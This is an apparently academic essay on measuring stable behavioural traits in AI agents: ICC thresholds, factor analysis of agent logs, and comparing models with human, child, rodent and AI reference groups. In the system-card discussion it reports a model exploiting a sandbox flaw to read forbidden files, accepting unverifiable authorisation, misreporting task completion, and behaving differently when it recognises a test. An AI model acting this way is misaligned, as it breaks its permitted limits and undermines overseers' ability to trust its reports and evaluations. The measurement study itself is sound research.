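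Random coding errors blur the differences between models, so any difference that remains is probably larger than measured. Errors related to a model's writing style can create false differences. For example, if the coder counts the phrase "let me now" as a plan, a model that often writes it will be scored as planning more than it does.

To remove the effects of task and harness, Zhao and colleagues fit a mixed-effects model to each feature. For trajectory i it reads

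y_i = μ + α_task + β_harness + γ_model + e_i.

Here y_i is the value of the feature, μ a baseline, α the effect of the type of task, β the effect of the harness, γ the deviation of the language model, and e whatever is left. They subtract the estimated α and β from each value, then add back the average of these corrections to keep the overall level the same. For example, if a harness that demands a plan before every command raises the share of planning by 12 percentage points, a run with 45% planning in this harness counts as 33%, leaving aside the task effect and the constant added back.

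The equation has to include the term γ from the start. If models that plan a lot use one particular harness, an equation without γ would count all of their planning as an effect of the harness and subtract it. The analysis also leaves out harnesses that ran only one model, since no calculation could separate the model's effect from the harness's.

The equation assumes that a harness shifts every model's score by the same amount, which is often false. In Gringras's experiment, one harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's sycophancy score and raised Llama 4's. Wiedmann and colleagues found that parts of an agent's configuration interacted strongly enough to reverse the direction of an effect. The equation has no term for such interactions, so they go into the leftover variation or, if a model ran in only a few harnesses, partly into the score that is supposed to belong to the model.

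### Three filters

Most of the 318 features carry little information about the model even after this adjustment, so Zhao and colleagues keep a feature only if it passes three tests.

The first test is whether a feature is stable within one type of task. They randomly split each model's runs on that type of task into two halves, average the feature in each half, and compute the correlation r between the halves across all combinations of model and task. An average over half the runs is noisier than one over all of them, so they use the formula 2r/(1 + r) to estimate the correlation for the full number of runs. The result must be at least 0.7, a common minimum in psychology, which corresponds to an r of about 0.54. This test left 179 features.

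The second test is whether the differences between models carry over from one type of task to another. If the models that plan most in software engineering also plan most in office work, the correlation between the two types of task is high. To pass, a feature must have an average correlation of at least 0.3 over all pairs of task types. Zhao and colleagues chose this figure because correlations between people's behaviour in different situations rarely exceed it. After this test, 118 features remained.

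The third requires an intraclass correlation (ICC) of at least 0.10. The ICC is the share of a feature's variation that lies between models rather than between runs of the same model. The final set had 79 features, 31 functional and 48 linguistic.

So the claim that agents have stable traits holds for about a quarter of the features, and the researchers selected those features for being stable. They repeated the entire procedure twelve times, leaving out one type of task each time. The overlap with the original set averaged 87% for functional features and 94% for linguistic ones, so the selection doesn't depend on any single type of task. Each repetition used most of the same data, though, and none included new models.

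The second filter also narrows what can count as a trait. A model that is reliably careful with money and reliably careless with code would have two clear dispositions, but a feature that measures carefulness might fail the filter because models rank differently from task to task.

### What an ICC of 0.10 means

A threshold of 0.10 sounds low. Suppose a feature has a variance of 0.02 between models and 0.18 between runs of the same model. Then

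ICC = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.18) = 0.10,

and nine tenths of the variation comes from differences between runs. If a team averages n runs of each model, the variance between models stays the same while the other part shrinks to 0.18/n. With 30 runs, the reliability of the average is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.18/30) = 0.02 / 0.026 ≈ 0.77.

Suppose an agent either asks for confirmation before deleting a file or doesn't. Across models, agents ask in 28% of runs, and the models' individual rates have a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, which gives the two variances above. One model asks in 14% of its runs and another in 42%. In a single run of each, there is a 56% chance that both do the same thing, a 36% chance that only the more careful model asks and an 8% chance that only the less careful one does. With 30 runs of each, there is about a 99% chance that the more careful model asks more often.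 The averages help a company choose between the models, but a user about to start one task still can't tell whether the agent will ask.

With an ICC of 0.10, five runs per model would give a reliability of only 0.36, and a reliability of 0.90 would take 81 runs. Fewer runs are needed when the systems differ more. Wiedmann and colleagues found that about five runs were enough to compare their agent configurations, although rerunning the same configuration changed whether the agent finished at all in 42% of cases. Their configurations differed widely, from no extra information to a complete recipe for the task.

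However many runs a team averages in one harness, the result may still hold only for that harness.

### Why animal figures are not comparable

Biologists call the same ratio repeatability. *Understanding different types of repeatability and intra-class correlation*, by Nakagawa, Westneat and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis that found an average of about 0.37 for animal behaviour. The ICCs of the 79 features that passed the filters range from 0.10 to 0.49 and average about 0.2. The two averages come from different calculations, so they don't show that AI models have about half as much personality as animals.

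One difference is that Zhao and colleagues remove the variation due to task and harness before computing the ICC, so it isn't in the denominator. If that variation were 0.20 in the example above, including it would lower the model's share from 0.10 to 0.02/0.40, or 0.05. Nakagawa and colleagues call the higher figure adjusted and the lower one unadjusted. They recommend the adjusted version when the extra variation is an accident of the study design, and the unadjusted one when it is a real part of the animals' lives. For AI agents, the choice of harness may be an accident of the benchmark, but users really do bring different tasks. Animal studies mix both versions, sometimes unintentionally, because standard software doesn't report the variation due to fixed effects such as temperature.

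An animal study usually compares individuals of one species, whereas the 80 models come from many companies and several generations. If the sample contained only the newest models and these resembled one another, the ICC would fall even though no model had changed.

Repeated measurement also differed between the animals and the agents. Most of the animal studies behind the average tested each individual twice on a single behaviour. The agents' runs involved different problems even within one type of task, which adds variation between runs and lowers their ICC. But an animal may be hungrier or more experienced at the second test, while a model's weights stay the same. These two differences bias the comparison in opposite directions, by unknown amounts.

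Individual animals can be hard to predict from their averages too. *Consistency and flexibility of character in free-ranging male African elephants* reports a repeatability of 0.14 for aggression in individual elephants, while the social occasion accounted for 0.27. For affiliation, the figures were 0.17 and 0.21. A single observation of an elephant would therefore be weak evidence of how aggressive it usually is.

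Even within AI research, an ICC can measure different things. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) computes an ICC for one agent with tasks as the groups. A high value means that the agent does consistently better on some tasks than on others. It doesn't measure how the agent differs from other agents.

### General shifts and particular reactions

A model can differ from others by doing more of something everywhere or by reacting differently to particular situations. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, separate the two with a very simple task. They had ten models with public weights rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, for example how exciting, how concrete or how masculine a word is. Each model rated each word five times, which gave 74.9 million ratings. For word i, model j and repetition k, they write

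y_ijk = μ + τ_i + β_j + ι_ij + ε_ijk.

The term τ is the part of a word's rating that the models share, β is a model's general tendency to rate high or low, ι is the model's deviation specific to that word, and ε is the noise between repetitions. Suppose the models on average give "thunder" a 6 for excitement. A model that generally rates words one point above average would be expected to give it a 7. If it reliably gives an 8, the extra point is ι.

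Agreement between models about the words accounted for 32.1% of the variation, and models' particular reactions to words, which Kriegmair and Wulff call idiosyncrasy, accounted for 16.9%. General shifts and noise made up the rest. Idiosyncrasy ranged from 4.8% for ratings of how positive a word is to 34.0% for ratings of how masculine or feminine it is. In simulated data without any particular reactions, the same method put idiosyncrasy at less than 0.033%, so chance can't explain the result. A model's reactions on 13 scales also predicted its reactions on the fourteenth 1.7 to 3.4 times as well as other models' reactions did.

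The term ι can still include response bias, because β captures only a constant shift. A model that tends to use the ends of a scale will rate exciting words higher than the other models do and dull words lower. Psychologists count this habit as a response style, but here it goes into ι because its effect depends on the word. The instructions for the excitement scale ran backwards, from 1 for excited to 9 for calm. A model that sometimes overlooked this would also seem to have idiosyncratic reactions to words, and this scale had the second-highest idiosyncrasy, at 22.6%. The simulations included neither habit, so they can't show how much of the 16.9% comes from either one.

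The 16.9% is also not comparable to the ICC of Zhao and colleagues. Their ICC measures how far models differ in general, which corresponds to β, the part that Kriegmair and Wulff set aside as bias. Both choices make sense for their material, because a model that gives every word a high number reveals little about how it understands words, whereas a trait score should record that a model plans more than others in every kind of task. Particular reactions matter more when a system's behaviour depends on the situation, and a study of actions could estimate them with the same equation if every model faced the same situations. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether a model's reactions to words predict anything it does.

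### From 79 features to six factors

Many of the 79 features rise and fall together, so Zhao and colleagues use factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions. They average each feature over a model's runs, put all features on a common scale and compute how strongly each pair correlates across models. They keep a factor only if it accounts for more of these correlations than the corresponding factor does in 95% of 500 sets of random numbers. They then rotate the factors so that each feature relates strongly to as few of them as possible. A feature's loading is the strength of its relation to a factor, and the loadings show what each factor consists of.

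The functional features gave two factors, which explain 78% of their variance, and the linguistic features gave four, which explain 71%. The researchers named the factors afterwards.

| Factor | What a high-scoring model does | Among the highest | Among the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States its next move at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o4-mini |
| Deliberate | Analyses each result before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Nano |
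| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of notes | GPT-4o, Llama 3 models | GPT-5 Codex models |
| Responsible | Uses "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.7 models |
| Energetic | Narrates its checks with words like "great" | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, GLM-4.6 | GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 |
| Absolutist | Uses "not", "never", "all" and "always" often | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5.6, MiniMax M2.1 |

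The scores are norm-referenced, so adding forty models to the sample would change everyone's score.

The two functional factors result partly from how the features are calculated. Of the 31 functional features, ten measure how much a model plans: the overall share of planning, its share in each third of the run, and how often planning follows each of six actions. If a model plans in 60% of its steps whatever came before, planning will follow evaluation, reflection and decisions about 60% of the time, so these features must correlate. Another nine measure the amount of reasoning in the same way. An analysis of these features was therefore very likely to find one factor for planning and one for reasoning. Critics of the mouse experiments made a similar objection about related measures.

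The feature with the highest loading on the Planful factor is how often planning follows evaluation, but the human coder and GPT-OSS-120B never labelled the same step as evaluation. The features are highly reliable (the share of planning has a split-half reliability of 0.96), but this shows that the labels for each model are consistent, not that they are correct.

A low score may also reflect what the logs leave out. Almost every OpenAI model scores below average on planning, but OpenAI doesn't release the raw reasoning of models such as o3 and GPT-5.1. A model could plan in its hidden reasoning and then send only commands. OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models also score low, although their weights are public and a harness can record their reasoning. If the harnesses did record it, these low scores are evidence that hidden reasoning isn't the whole explanation.

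When the researchers left out one type of task at a time, both functional factors reappeared almost unchanged. The linguistic factors varied more, and their number ranged from three to six. The Absolutist factor changed considerably without the software engineering tasks and had no counterpart without the dialogues.

Claude Opus 4.5 appears twice in the published scores, once under its plain name and once with its release date. If both entries are the same model, as the names suggest, their scores should match. On five factors they differ by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations. On the Absolutist factor they differ by 3.0, with one entry far above average and the other below it. Differences in the tasks and harnesses behind the two entries could explain this gap, but the adjustment was supposed to remove their effects.

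### What "responsible" measures

The Responsible factor's highest loading, 0.92, is on a LIWC-22 score called clout, which measures how confident and high-status a text sounds. References to other people, politeness and words of belonging have loadings nearly as high. "We" has a loading of 0.79 and "you" 0.71. Using the word "I" lowers a model's score, with a loading of −0.62, as does using expressions of certainty such as "actually". The factor doesn't measure whether a model asks before deleting something, reports its own mistakes or claims to have finished when it hasn't, although these are part of what "responsible" ordinarily means.

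If an agent removes the wrong folder and writes "I actually deleted your data", it takes responsibility in the usual sense, but its wording lowers its score. Writing "We can tidy this up together, thanks" would raise the score. The analysed text also includes the model's reasoning where the logs contain it, which is another source of error. A model that habitually starts its reasoning with "we need to" will use "we" more often without addressing anybody.

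Newer models score lower on the "responsible" factor (a correlation of −0.68 with release date), and models with higher scores succeed at fewer tasks (−0.31). The lower scores mean that newer models write "we" and "please" less often, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to a change of style, probably from training that rewards terse work on tasks. The label "responsible" makes this sound like an alarming decline in the conduct of AI agents.

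Other factor names have the same problem to different degrees. The Talkative factor measures whether a model writes in full sentences, not how much it writes, so a model that answers in one complete sentence can score as more talkative than one that writes pages of notes. "Energetic" describes a tone. "Planful" is closer to what the features count, if the coder's labels are right.

Factor analysis shows which features go together, and a factor's name is a guess about why. Researchers can test that guess by deriving predictions from it. If the Responsible factor deserves its name, models that score high on it should more often ask for confirmation before an irreversible command and admit a planted error, in situations where the wording of their messages doesn't affect the count. A link with politeness alone would not justify the name. Until someone runs such a test, a name like "addresses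 the reader" would describe the factor better.

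## Choosing the reference group

The factor scores of Zhao and colleagues depend on which models are in their sample, and comparisons with living things likewise depend on the group chosen. In the classic shuttle-box test, a rat in a cage with two halves gets a signal shortly before a shock and can avoid the shock by crossing to the other half in time. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) gives language models a text version of this test and compares their results with a 70% success rate for rats. That rate comes from a study of exercise, in which the rats had trained on a treadmill. Rats without treadmill training succeeded about 53% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 60%, which is below the rate for the trained rats but above the rate for the others.

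A reference group must be defined precisely enough for a reader to tell who belongs to it. "Rats" is too vague, and "people" is even vaguer. The team also has to know how the members were selected and who dropped out. If half the volunteers abandon a long online test, those who finish are probably more patient than people in general, which would make a comparison of persistence misleading. The data must be recent enough to describe the population as it is now. Finally, the group must take the same test as the system, with the same items, time limits and scoring, or at least the effect of any differences must have been measured.

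Beyond these requirements, the choice of population depends on the decision at hand. A hospital that wants an AI system to answer its telephone needs to know how its present staff react when a caller insists on a wrong dose, which it can't learn from an average over all people. A developer about to release a new version will want to compare it with the old one, and a customer will want to compare it with other products on sale. In the invented example, a system dropped 22% of its correct answers under pressure, a larger share than 34 of 40 other systems did. If the hospital's staff drop 30% on the same test, it is correct to describe the system both as yielding compared with other AI systems and as steady compared with the staff.

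### People in general

*A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison of chatbots with a broad human sample. Mei and colleagues had two versions of ChatGPT, both long since replaced, fill in a personality questionnaire and play games from behavioural economics. In one, the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum of money to give to a stranger. The human results came from tens of thousands of people, mostly students, in more than 50 countries. The researchers drew one choice at random from the chatbot and one from the human pool, and asked which of the two was more common among humans. By this standard, they couldn't distinguish the newer version, ChatGPT-4, from a random person. When its behaviour differed from the human average, it tended to be more generous and cooperative.

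The standard favours typical choices. Suppose 60% of people give away half the money and the others give various other amounts. A system that always gives half ties with 60% of randomly chosen people and beats the other 40%, although no group of people behaves so uniformly. The spread in the human pool comes mainly from differences between people, while the spread over a chatbot's sessions is variation within one system. It is therefore better to compare a system's trait score with the scores of individual people, each measured several times, than with a pool of single choices.

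A pool from 50 countries can also hide which people a system resembles. Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, put questions from the World Values Survey to one of OpenAI's GPT models and compared its answers with those of people in many countries. The further a country was from the United States culturally, the less the model's answers resembled those of its people (r = −0.70). In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) similarly found that a model's answers tended to resemble those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When they told the model to answer as someone from a particular country, its answers moved towards that country's, though sometimes by relying on stereotypes. The resemblance therefore depends partly on the instructions. Both studies'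 figures describe the models of 2023, but the reason to compare countries separately still applies. A team should report results country by country where it can, because a system may be close to the average of the pool and far from most of the countries in it.

Most human baselines in AI research fall well short of a pool like this one. The position paper *Human baselines in model evaluations need rigor and transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviews 115 of them. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), the faults it found include small convenience samples, different test items for people and models, and results with no statement of uncertainty. In a study with such a sample, "human level" may mean the level of a few graduate students. The position paper also turns its recommendations into a reporting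 checklist.

### A scale for the whole of humanity

Romero and colleagues want to replace such samples with the world population. Their scales measure abilities, not dispositions, but they are the most ambitious attempt yet to give AI results a human reference, and anyone doing the same for a trait score would face the same obstacles.

One method starts with test questions for which human success rates are public. The sources include two international school surveys (PISA and TIMSS), a reasoning test taken by 168,415 British adults, and a set of questions answered by 189 residents of the United States and Britain. A language model then rates how much each question demands on 18 scales, from 0 to 5 or more. The scales include logical reasoning, attention, knowledge of the natural sciences and "volume", which reflects how long the task takes.

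Romero and colleagues next ask language models to estimate what share of all living people would answer each question correctly, because no one has that figure. In one PISA question, students are given a formula relating a man's number of steps per minute to the length of his pace, and must work out how fast he is walking if each pace is 0.80 metres. Of the 15-year-olds who took the survey, 19% got it right. In the prompt, the researchers describe these students, give the question and the 19%, and ask what the rate would be for a randomly chosen human in 2025, allowing for age, health, access to schooling, and what people forget after leaving school.

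The estimated share p then becomes a level on a logarithmic scale,

L = −log_B(p).

With a base B of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. This scale separates high levels of ability that percentages place close together. A system that can do what one person in a thousand can do and one that can do what one in a million can do would both be above the 99th percentile, but they are three levels apart.

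The rating scales originally assumed a base of 10 for every ability. To check this, Romero and colleagues take the questions that mainly demand a given ability, average the estimated difficulty at each rated level, and fit a straight line through the averages. If the line has slope m, each step up in the ratings divides the share of people who succeed by 10^m, so the base for that ability is B = 10^m. The estimated bases range from about 1 to about 32, and the table shows the effect of this variation.

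| Rated level | Assumed base of 10 | Knowledge (B ≈ 5.1) | Volume (B ≈ 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 person in 10 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 32 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 26 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 133 | 1 in 32,768 |

Without the correction, a system rated 3 for knowledge and 3 for volume would seem equally far ahead of people in both. At the other extreme, comprehension has a base of about 1. Since 1 divided by any power of 1 is still 1, we cannot use the rated levels of comprehension to estimate how many people would succeed. Romero and colleagues take this as a sign that the top levels need harder questions. For social cognition the line slopes downwards, meaning that questions rated as harder were easier for humans, probably because there were too few questions at the higher levels. This is a problem for extending the method to dispositions, since social cognition is the closest of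 the 18 scales to social behaviour.

This approach depends on the accuracy of the language models' estimates. Romero and colleagues tested this by giving five models the success rate of a subgroup, such as the women or the younger participants, and asking for the rate of the whole sample, which was known. On a public reasoning test called ICAR, the average error was only 3 to 4 percentage points, whereas using the subgroup's own rate gives an error of about 7. On TIMSS, the models' estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.5 to 0.7, while the unadjusted subgroup rates correlated at 0.83, so a researcher would have ranked the questions better by using the subgroup rates directly.

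TIMSS is the more relevant of the two because it covers 30 countries in this analysis, and its subgroups differ from the whole much as a convenient sample differs from humanity. Errors grew with cultural distance, which Romero and colleagues connect with the Western and English-speaking bias of language models. Even this test was easier than the real task, since each subgroup was part of the whole being predicted. The final step, to the world population, is untested and can't be tested until somebody gives the questions to a representative sample of that population.

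The data are also old. The PISA questions are from 2009 and the TIMSS questions from 2003 and 2011, so the older pupils in the 2003 survey are now in their mid-thirties. "Everyone alive" may also be the wrong population for many purposes. It includes babies and people with dementia, as Romero and colleagues acknowledge, which makes human level easier to reach than if the reference group were healthy, educated adults. They reply that the choice of population only fixes the units, much as the size of the Earth once fixed the metre, and that any group can then be placed on the scale. That answer is fair if the units are right. They may be roughly right for knowledge, but they aren't yet usable for comprehension and social cognition.

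A disposition, such as how readily someone gives in, has no success rate, so it would need a different starting point. A team could ask a language model to estimate what share of humanity would drop a correct answer after an objection, but even a good record of estimating success rates on school questions would not be evidence that this estimate is right.

### Children

Researchers have tested children and AI agents on the same tasks, which avoids extrapolation. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022) reports one such study, from before language models became dominant in the field. The Animal-AI Environment is a virtual arena where a player moves around looking for food. Its tasks come from research on animal minds and include mazes, food that disappears behind a barrier, and objects that can serve as tools. The AI agents were entries in a 2019 competition. Their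 developers knew which objects could appear in the arena but had never seen the tasks.

Fifty-two children aged 6 to 10 and 30 agents took 40 of these tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the children averaged 0.61 and the agents 0.34. The two groups did about equally well at simply finding food and choosing between pieces of it, and the children were clearly better at everything harder. At least six children solved each task, which is useful to know because researchers often assume that a task is easy for humans without testing people on it. The children's average was still below the pass mark, and they did badly when they had to use tools.

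The two groups took nearly the same test, but the children used arrow keys. They also got twice as much time per task to make up for slower reactions and having to watch a screen, though nobody knows whether that was the right amount.

How the groups were formed matters more. The researchers recruited the children through a sign-up form on social media. Of the 107 who provided some data, 59 finished all 40 tasks, and others may have stopped because they were bored, stuck or had a browser crash. The researchers then excluded any child or agent that failed two of the four simplest tasks, which removed 7 of the 59 children but 24 of the 54 agents with complete results. The rule was reasonable, since testing an agent that can't walk up to food reveals nothing about its memory or its ability to take detours. But the 30 remaining agents were the better performers in the competition, so their average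 of 0.34 overstates how well AI agents of 2019 performed as a group.

The study doesn't support statements such as "this agent behaves like a seven-year-old". The age groups didn't differ significantly in the main analysis, and with only 7 six-year-olds and 10 seven-year-olds, a difference would have to be large to be detected. When an algorithm sorted the children by their results, it found two loose groups, which were related to experience with video games. A norm based on this sample would therefore partly reflect how much a child plays video games.

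### Rodents

CheeseBench, the source of the shuttle-box example, does the same for rodents, but no rodents took the test. Bugaud rebuilt nine laboratory tasks as small maps made of text characters. Each turn, the model receives the map and chooses to go forward, turn left, turn right or stay. It receives rewards but no explanation of the goal, like a mouse in an unfamiliar maze. Of the thirteen language models tested, the best, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded in 86.7% of trials on average, compared with a rodent reference of 78.9%.

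The 78.9% is an estimate. For each task, Bugaud looked up published learning curves, converted their measure (such as how long a mouse took to find a platform) into success or failure, and judged what share of trials would have been successes at the end of training. By then the animals had completed 4 to 30 training sessions, whereas the models started without any practice. Seven of the nine values are for a single strain of laboratory mouse and two are for rats. Mouse strains differ markedly in behaviour, as the three-laboratory experiment of 1999 showed, so the reference does not represent any particular rodent population. Bugaud says the values are approximate and only good for orders of magnitude, which is much too coarse to judge a lead of eight points.

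The scoring method can inflate the model results. Each model did every task in three display modes: a map from above, a map of the area around the agent, and a rough imitation of a three-dimensional view. The overall score uses whichever mode went best on each task. The proprietary models had only ten trials per task and mode, so their best result is partly due to luck. A model with a 50% chance of success in every mode would have an expected score of about 63% under this rule. According to Bugaud, using only the map from above lowers the scores by roughly 5 to 15 points. That would put Claude Opus 4.7 between 72% and 82%, which could be above or below the rodents.

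Interface settings also affect the score. With one open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Bugaud varied how many past steps the model could see, how many moves it had to plan at once and how the prompt was worded. Its average ranged from 20%, when it had to plan sixteen moves without feedback, to 57%, when it saw only the latest step and its own notes. The settings don't account for all of this variation. The default configuration was run separately for three of the comparisons and averaged 31.1%, 45.9% and 46.7%, so merely repeating a run can apparently shift the result by 15 points. Whatever the cause, a score that varies this much can't be placed precisely above or below a mouse's. Bugaud concludes that the benchmark measures a model together with its interface.

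In one task the model gets information that the animal lacks. A mouse in the Morris water maze has to find a platform hidden under the surface. The model's text map marks the platform with a symbol, and a simple program that moves to the symbol succeeds every time.

CheeseBench's results are more informative task by task than as an average. Most of the proprietary models scored 10% to 40% in the shuttle box, well below either group of rats, while the open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B reached 95%. Bugaud suggests that the stronger models are more cautious about acting while the rewards are still unclear. If so, their low scores would reflect caution, although the test was designed to measure learning. A mouse experimenter would check this by giving more trials, and the same check would work here because a cautious model should catch up, unlike one that can't learn the task.

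### Other AI systems

Earlier versions and rival products are the easiest reference group to test and the most useful for most practical decisions. Developers publish such comparisons in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes an automated audit that tests a model in many situations for misaligned conduct, such as helping with misuse, misleading users or getting around restrictions. Overall, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

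Mythos 5.1 behaved better than its direct predecessor, Mythos 5, but slightly worse than Opus 5, so whether a customer would get a better-behaved model by switching to it depends on which model they use now. The separate measures are more useful here than the total. Mythos 5.1 helped with misuse more readily than Opus 5 and more often accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't check, but it was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or to report a task as finished when it wasn't.

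The comparison group changes from one card to the next. When Sonnet 5 came out in June, Anthropic described it as better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment but behind recent Opus and Mythos models. In July, Anthropic called Opus 5 its most aligned model so far on the audit, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Readers can infer a rough ranking from these statements only if they assume the audit stayed the same between cards.

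The September audit mostly tests the model itself, with various instructions and harnesses, rather than finished products such as the Claude app. This matters because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share weights but count as different systems. Fable 5.1 has filters that pass some computer security requests to Opus 4.8 and some biology and AI research requests to Opus 5, so its behaviour comes from three models. With these filters, it tested as slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the older models answered some requests that the new one would have refused.

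Even a company comparing its own models can't always keep the conditions the same. During outside testing, Fable 5.1 once used a flaw in a partner's sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, to read files it shouldn't have had access to. The partner searched its records and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Opus 5 had not, but the partner had repaired the flaw before Opus 5 ran, so nobody knows whether it would have. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use also suggested that Fable 5.1 was slightly more inclined to misstate what a user wanted when it gave instructions to other agents. Anthropic had changed its safeguards and its instructions for those agents in the meantime, which it says could explain the difference.

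The same card contains a well-designed comparison. Anthropic wanted to know how often its models mention a grader that nobody has told them about. It took coding tasks from 16 training environments, compared Mythos 5.1's training records with new runs of Opus 5 on the same tasks, and had the same judge rate both. The two models mentioned such a grader about equally often. Anthropic had picked environments where these remarks were common, so the rates don't describe ordinary use, but the comparison between the models is sound.

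Other companies' models are harder to use as a reference group. The card's main findings on behaviour compare Mythos 5.1 only with other Anthropic models. Its figures for other companies' models generally come from those companies' publications or from public leaderboards, though Anthropic ran some of the tests itself. When each company tests its own model with its own harness and settings, the models have not taken the same test. A customer choosing between suppliers would get a better comparison from an outside tester that runs every product in one harness, or each in the harness it ships with.

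Systems can also differ in how often they recognise a test and act on it. The November card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which the blogger cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports how often a model's internal activity showed that it took the situation for a test and let this influence a substantive choice. This happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. If a model misbehaved in 4% of situations it treated as real and 2% of those it treated as tests, raising the share of recognised tests from 32% to 43% would lower its measured rate from about 3.4% to 3.1% with no change in its disposition. That effect is small, but the differences between successive models can be small too. The true effect is unknown, and cheema complains that the card gives almost no estimate of its size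 or even its direction.

A large group of systems may also contain less information than its size suggests. Many models are variants of one another or have learned from one another's output. If n systems fall into families of m members each, and ρ is the correlation between members of a family, then for estimating an average they are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent systems. Forty systems in eight families of five, with a correlation of 0.6, count as about twelve. Adding a sixth variant to each family would hardly help, while a model from a new developer would.

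### When the whole group moves

Human norms go out of date slowly. James Flynn reported in 1984 that Americans' scores on intelligence tests had risen by almost 14 points between 1932 and 1978, and publishers had to keep making new norms to keep the average at 100. AI systems can change by more than that in a few months, so Romero and colleagues reject a population of models as a reference point, calling it very volatile.

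A norm-referenced score can't register a change that all systems share. Such a score often takes the form

z = (x − M) / s,

where x is the system's result, M the average of the group and s its standard deviation. Say a system drops 22% of its correct answers under pressure, the group average is 15% and the standard deviation is 7 points. Its z is 1. A year later, developers have all trained their new models to please users, and everyone drops 10 points more. The system's successor drops 32%, the average is 25%, and z is still 1. Every ranking stays as it was, although users can now talk any of these systems out of many more correct answers.

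The decline of "we" and "please" in newer models is a real change of this kind. If Zhao and colleagues recomputed their norms using only the newest models, a model whose politeness is average in the present sample would count as polite.

Comparing each model only with its predecessor has a related weakness. If the rate at which models give in rises by 1.5 points with each release and the margin of error is 2 points, no single comparison will show a clear increase, even though the rate rises by 9 points over six releases. Also comparing each release with several older models, as Anthropic does to some extent, makes a gradual increase easier to notice if some of those models are old enough.

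A team can tell whether its test or the systems have changed by keeping a few systems as permanent anchors and rerunning them whenever it tests new ones. Human testers can't do this, because the test-takers of 1932 are no longer available. Models with public weights make the best anchors, because a supplier can withdraw a closed model at any time. If the anchors' scores change, something in the test or its conditions has changed, but if only the newer systems' scores differ, the difference comes from those systems. The report should give the raw rate, here 22% or 32%, next to the norm-referenced score, together with the date and the list of systems in the group.

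Comparison with anchors can mislead once a battery is public, because its items can end up in the training data of later models. The anchors were trained before that, so their scores will not change, but new systems may do well because they were trained on the items. To check for this, the team has to write new items of the same kind and test the anchors and the new systems on both sets. If the anchors score equally well on the two sets and the new systems score better on the old one, prior exposure to the items is the likely reason.

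## Comparing one system with a reference group

A team can use a reference group to work out how unusual a new system is. Suppose a test scores systems by the share of false premises they accept. Twenty reference systems have an average score of 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.12, and the new system scores 0.64. Its z-score, the distance from the average in standard deviations, is (0.64 − 0.40)/0.12 = 2.0. If scores follow a normal curve, about 2.3% of systems would score higher.

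A percentile expresses the same position as a rank. The course notes *Norms and Standardized Scores* calculate it as

PR = 100 × (cf − 0.5f)/n,

where n is the size of the group, cf the number of members with that score or a lower one, and f the number with exactly that score. If 19 of the 20 reference systems score below 0.64 and one scores above it, the new system's percentile rank is 95. This needs no assumption about a normal curve, but in such a small group each system that the new one overtakes moves it by five points.

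The notes also warn against averaging percentile ranks, because equal differences in rank don't correspond to equal differences in score. On a normal curve with the mean and standard deviation above, the share of premises a system accepts has to rise by 3 percentage points to move it from the 50th percentile to the 60th, and by 13 points to move it from the 89th to the 99th.

### One case against a small sample

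The z-score treats the mean and standard deviation as known, although the team estimated both from only 20 systems. Even if the scores follow a normal curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.18. Neuropsychologists have this problem when they compare one patient with a small group of healthy people, and in 1998 John Crawford and David Howell proposed a test for it:

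t = (x − mean) / (s × √((n + 1)/n)).

The square root accounts for the uncertainty of the mean. A new system varies around the true mean with variance σ², and the estimated mean varies around it with variance σ²/n, so the difference between the two has variance σ²(n + 1)/n. For 20 systems the root is about 1.025, so t is about 1.95. To account for the uncertainty of s as well, the team compares t with the t distribution with n − 1 = 19 degrees of freedom, where the two-sided 5% threshold is 2.09 rather than the normal distribution's 1.96. The new system's t is below this threshold (p = 0.066), although its z-score of 2.0 is above the normal one.

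The new system must have had as many runs as the reference systems for the comparison to be fair. The spread of 0.12 already includes the chance error from the reference systems' number of runs. A system with fewer runs has a noisier score, so it will look unusual too often.

### When the reference systems are related

The calculation also assumes that the 20 systems are independent, but models may share a developer, a base model or training data. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) note in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of which derive from very few pretrained ones.

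Suppose the 20 systems form five families of four, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.6 within families. The formula from the previous section, n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), gives an effective sample size of 20/2.8, or about seven independent systems. Using seven as the sample size in the single-case test shows roughly how much the correlation affects the result.

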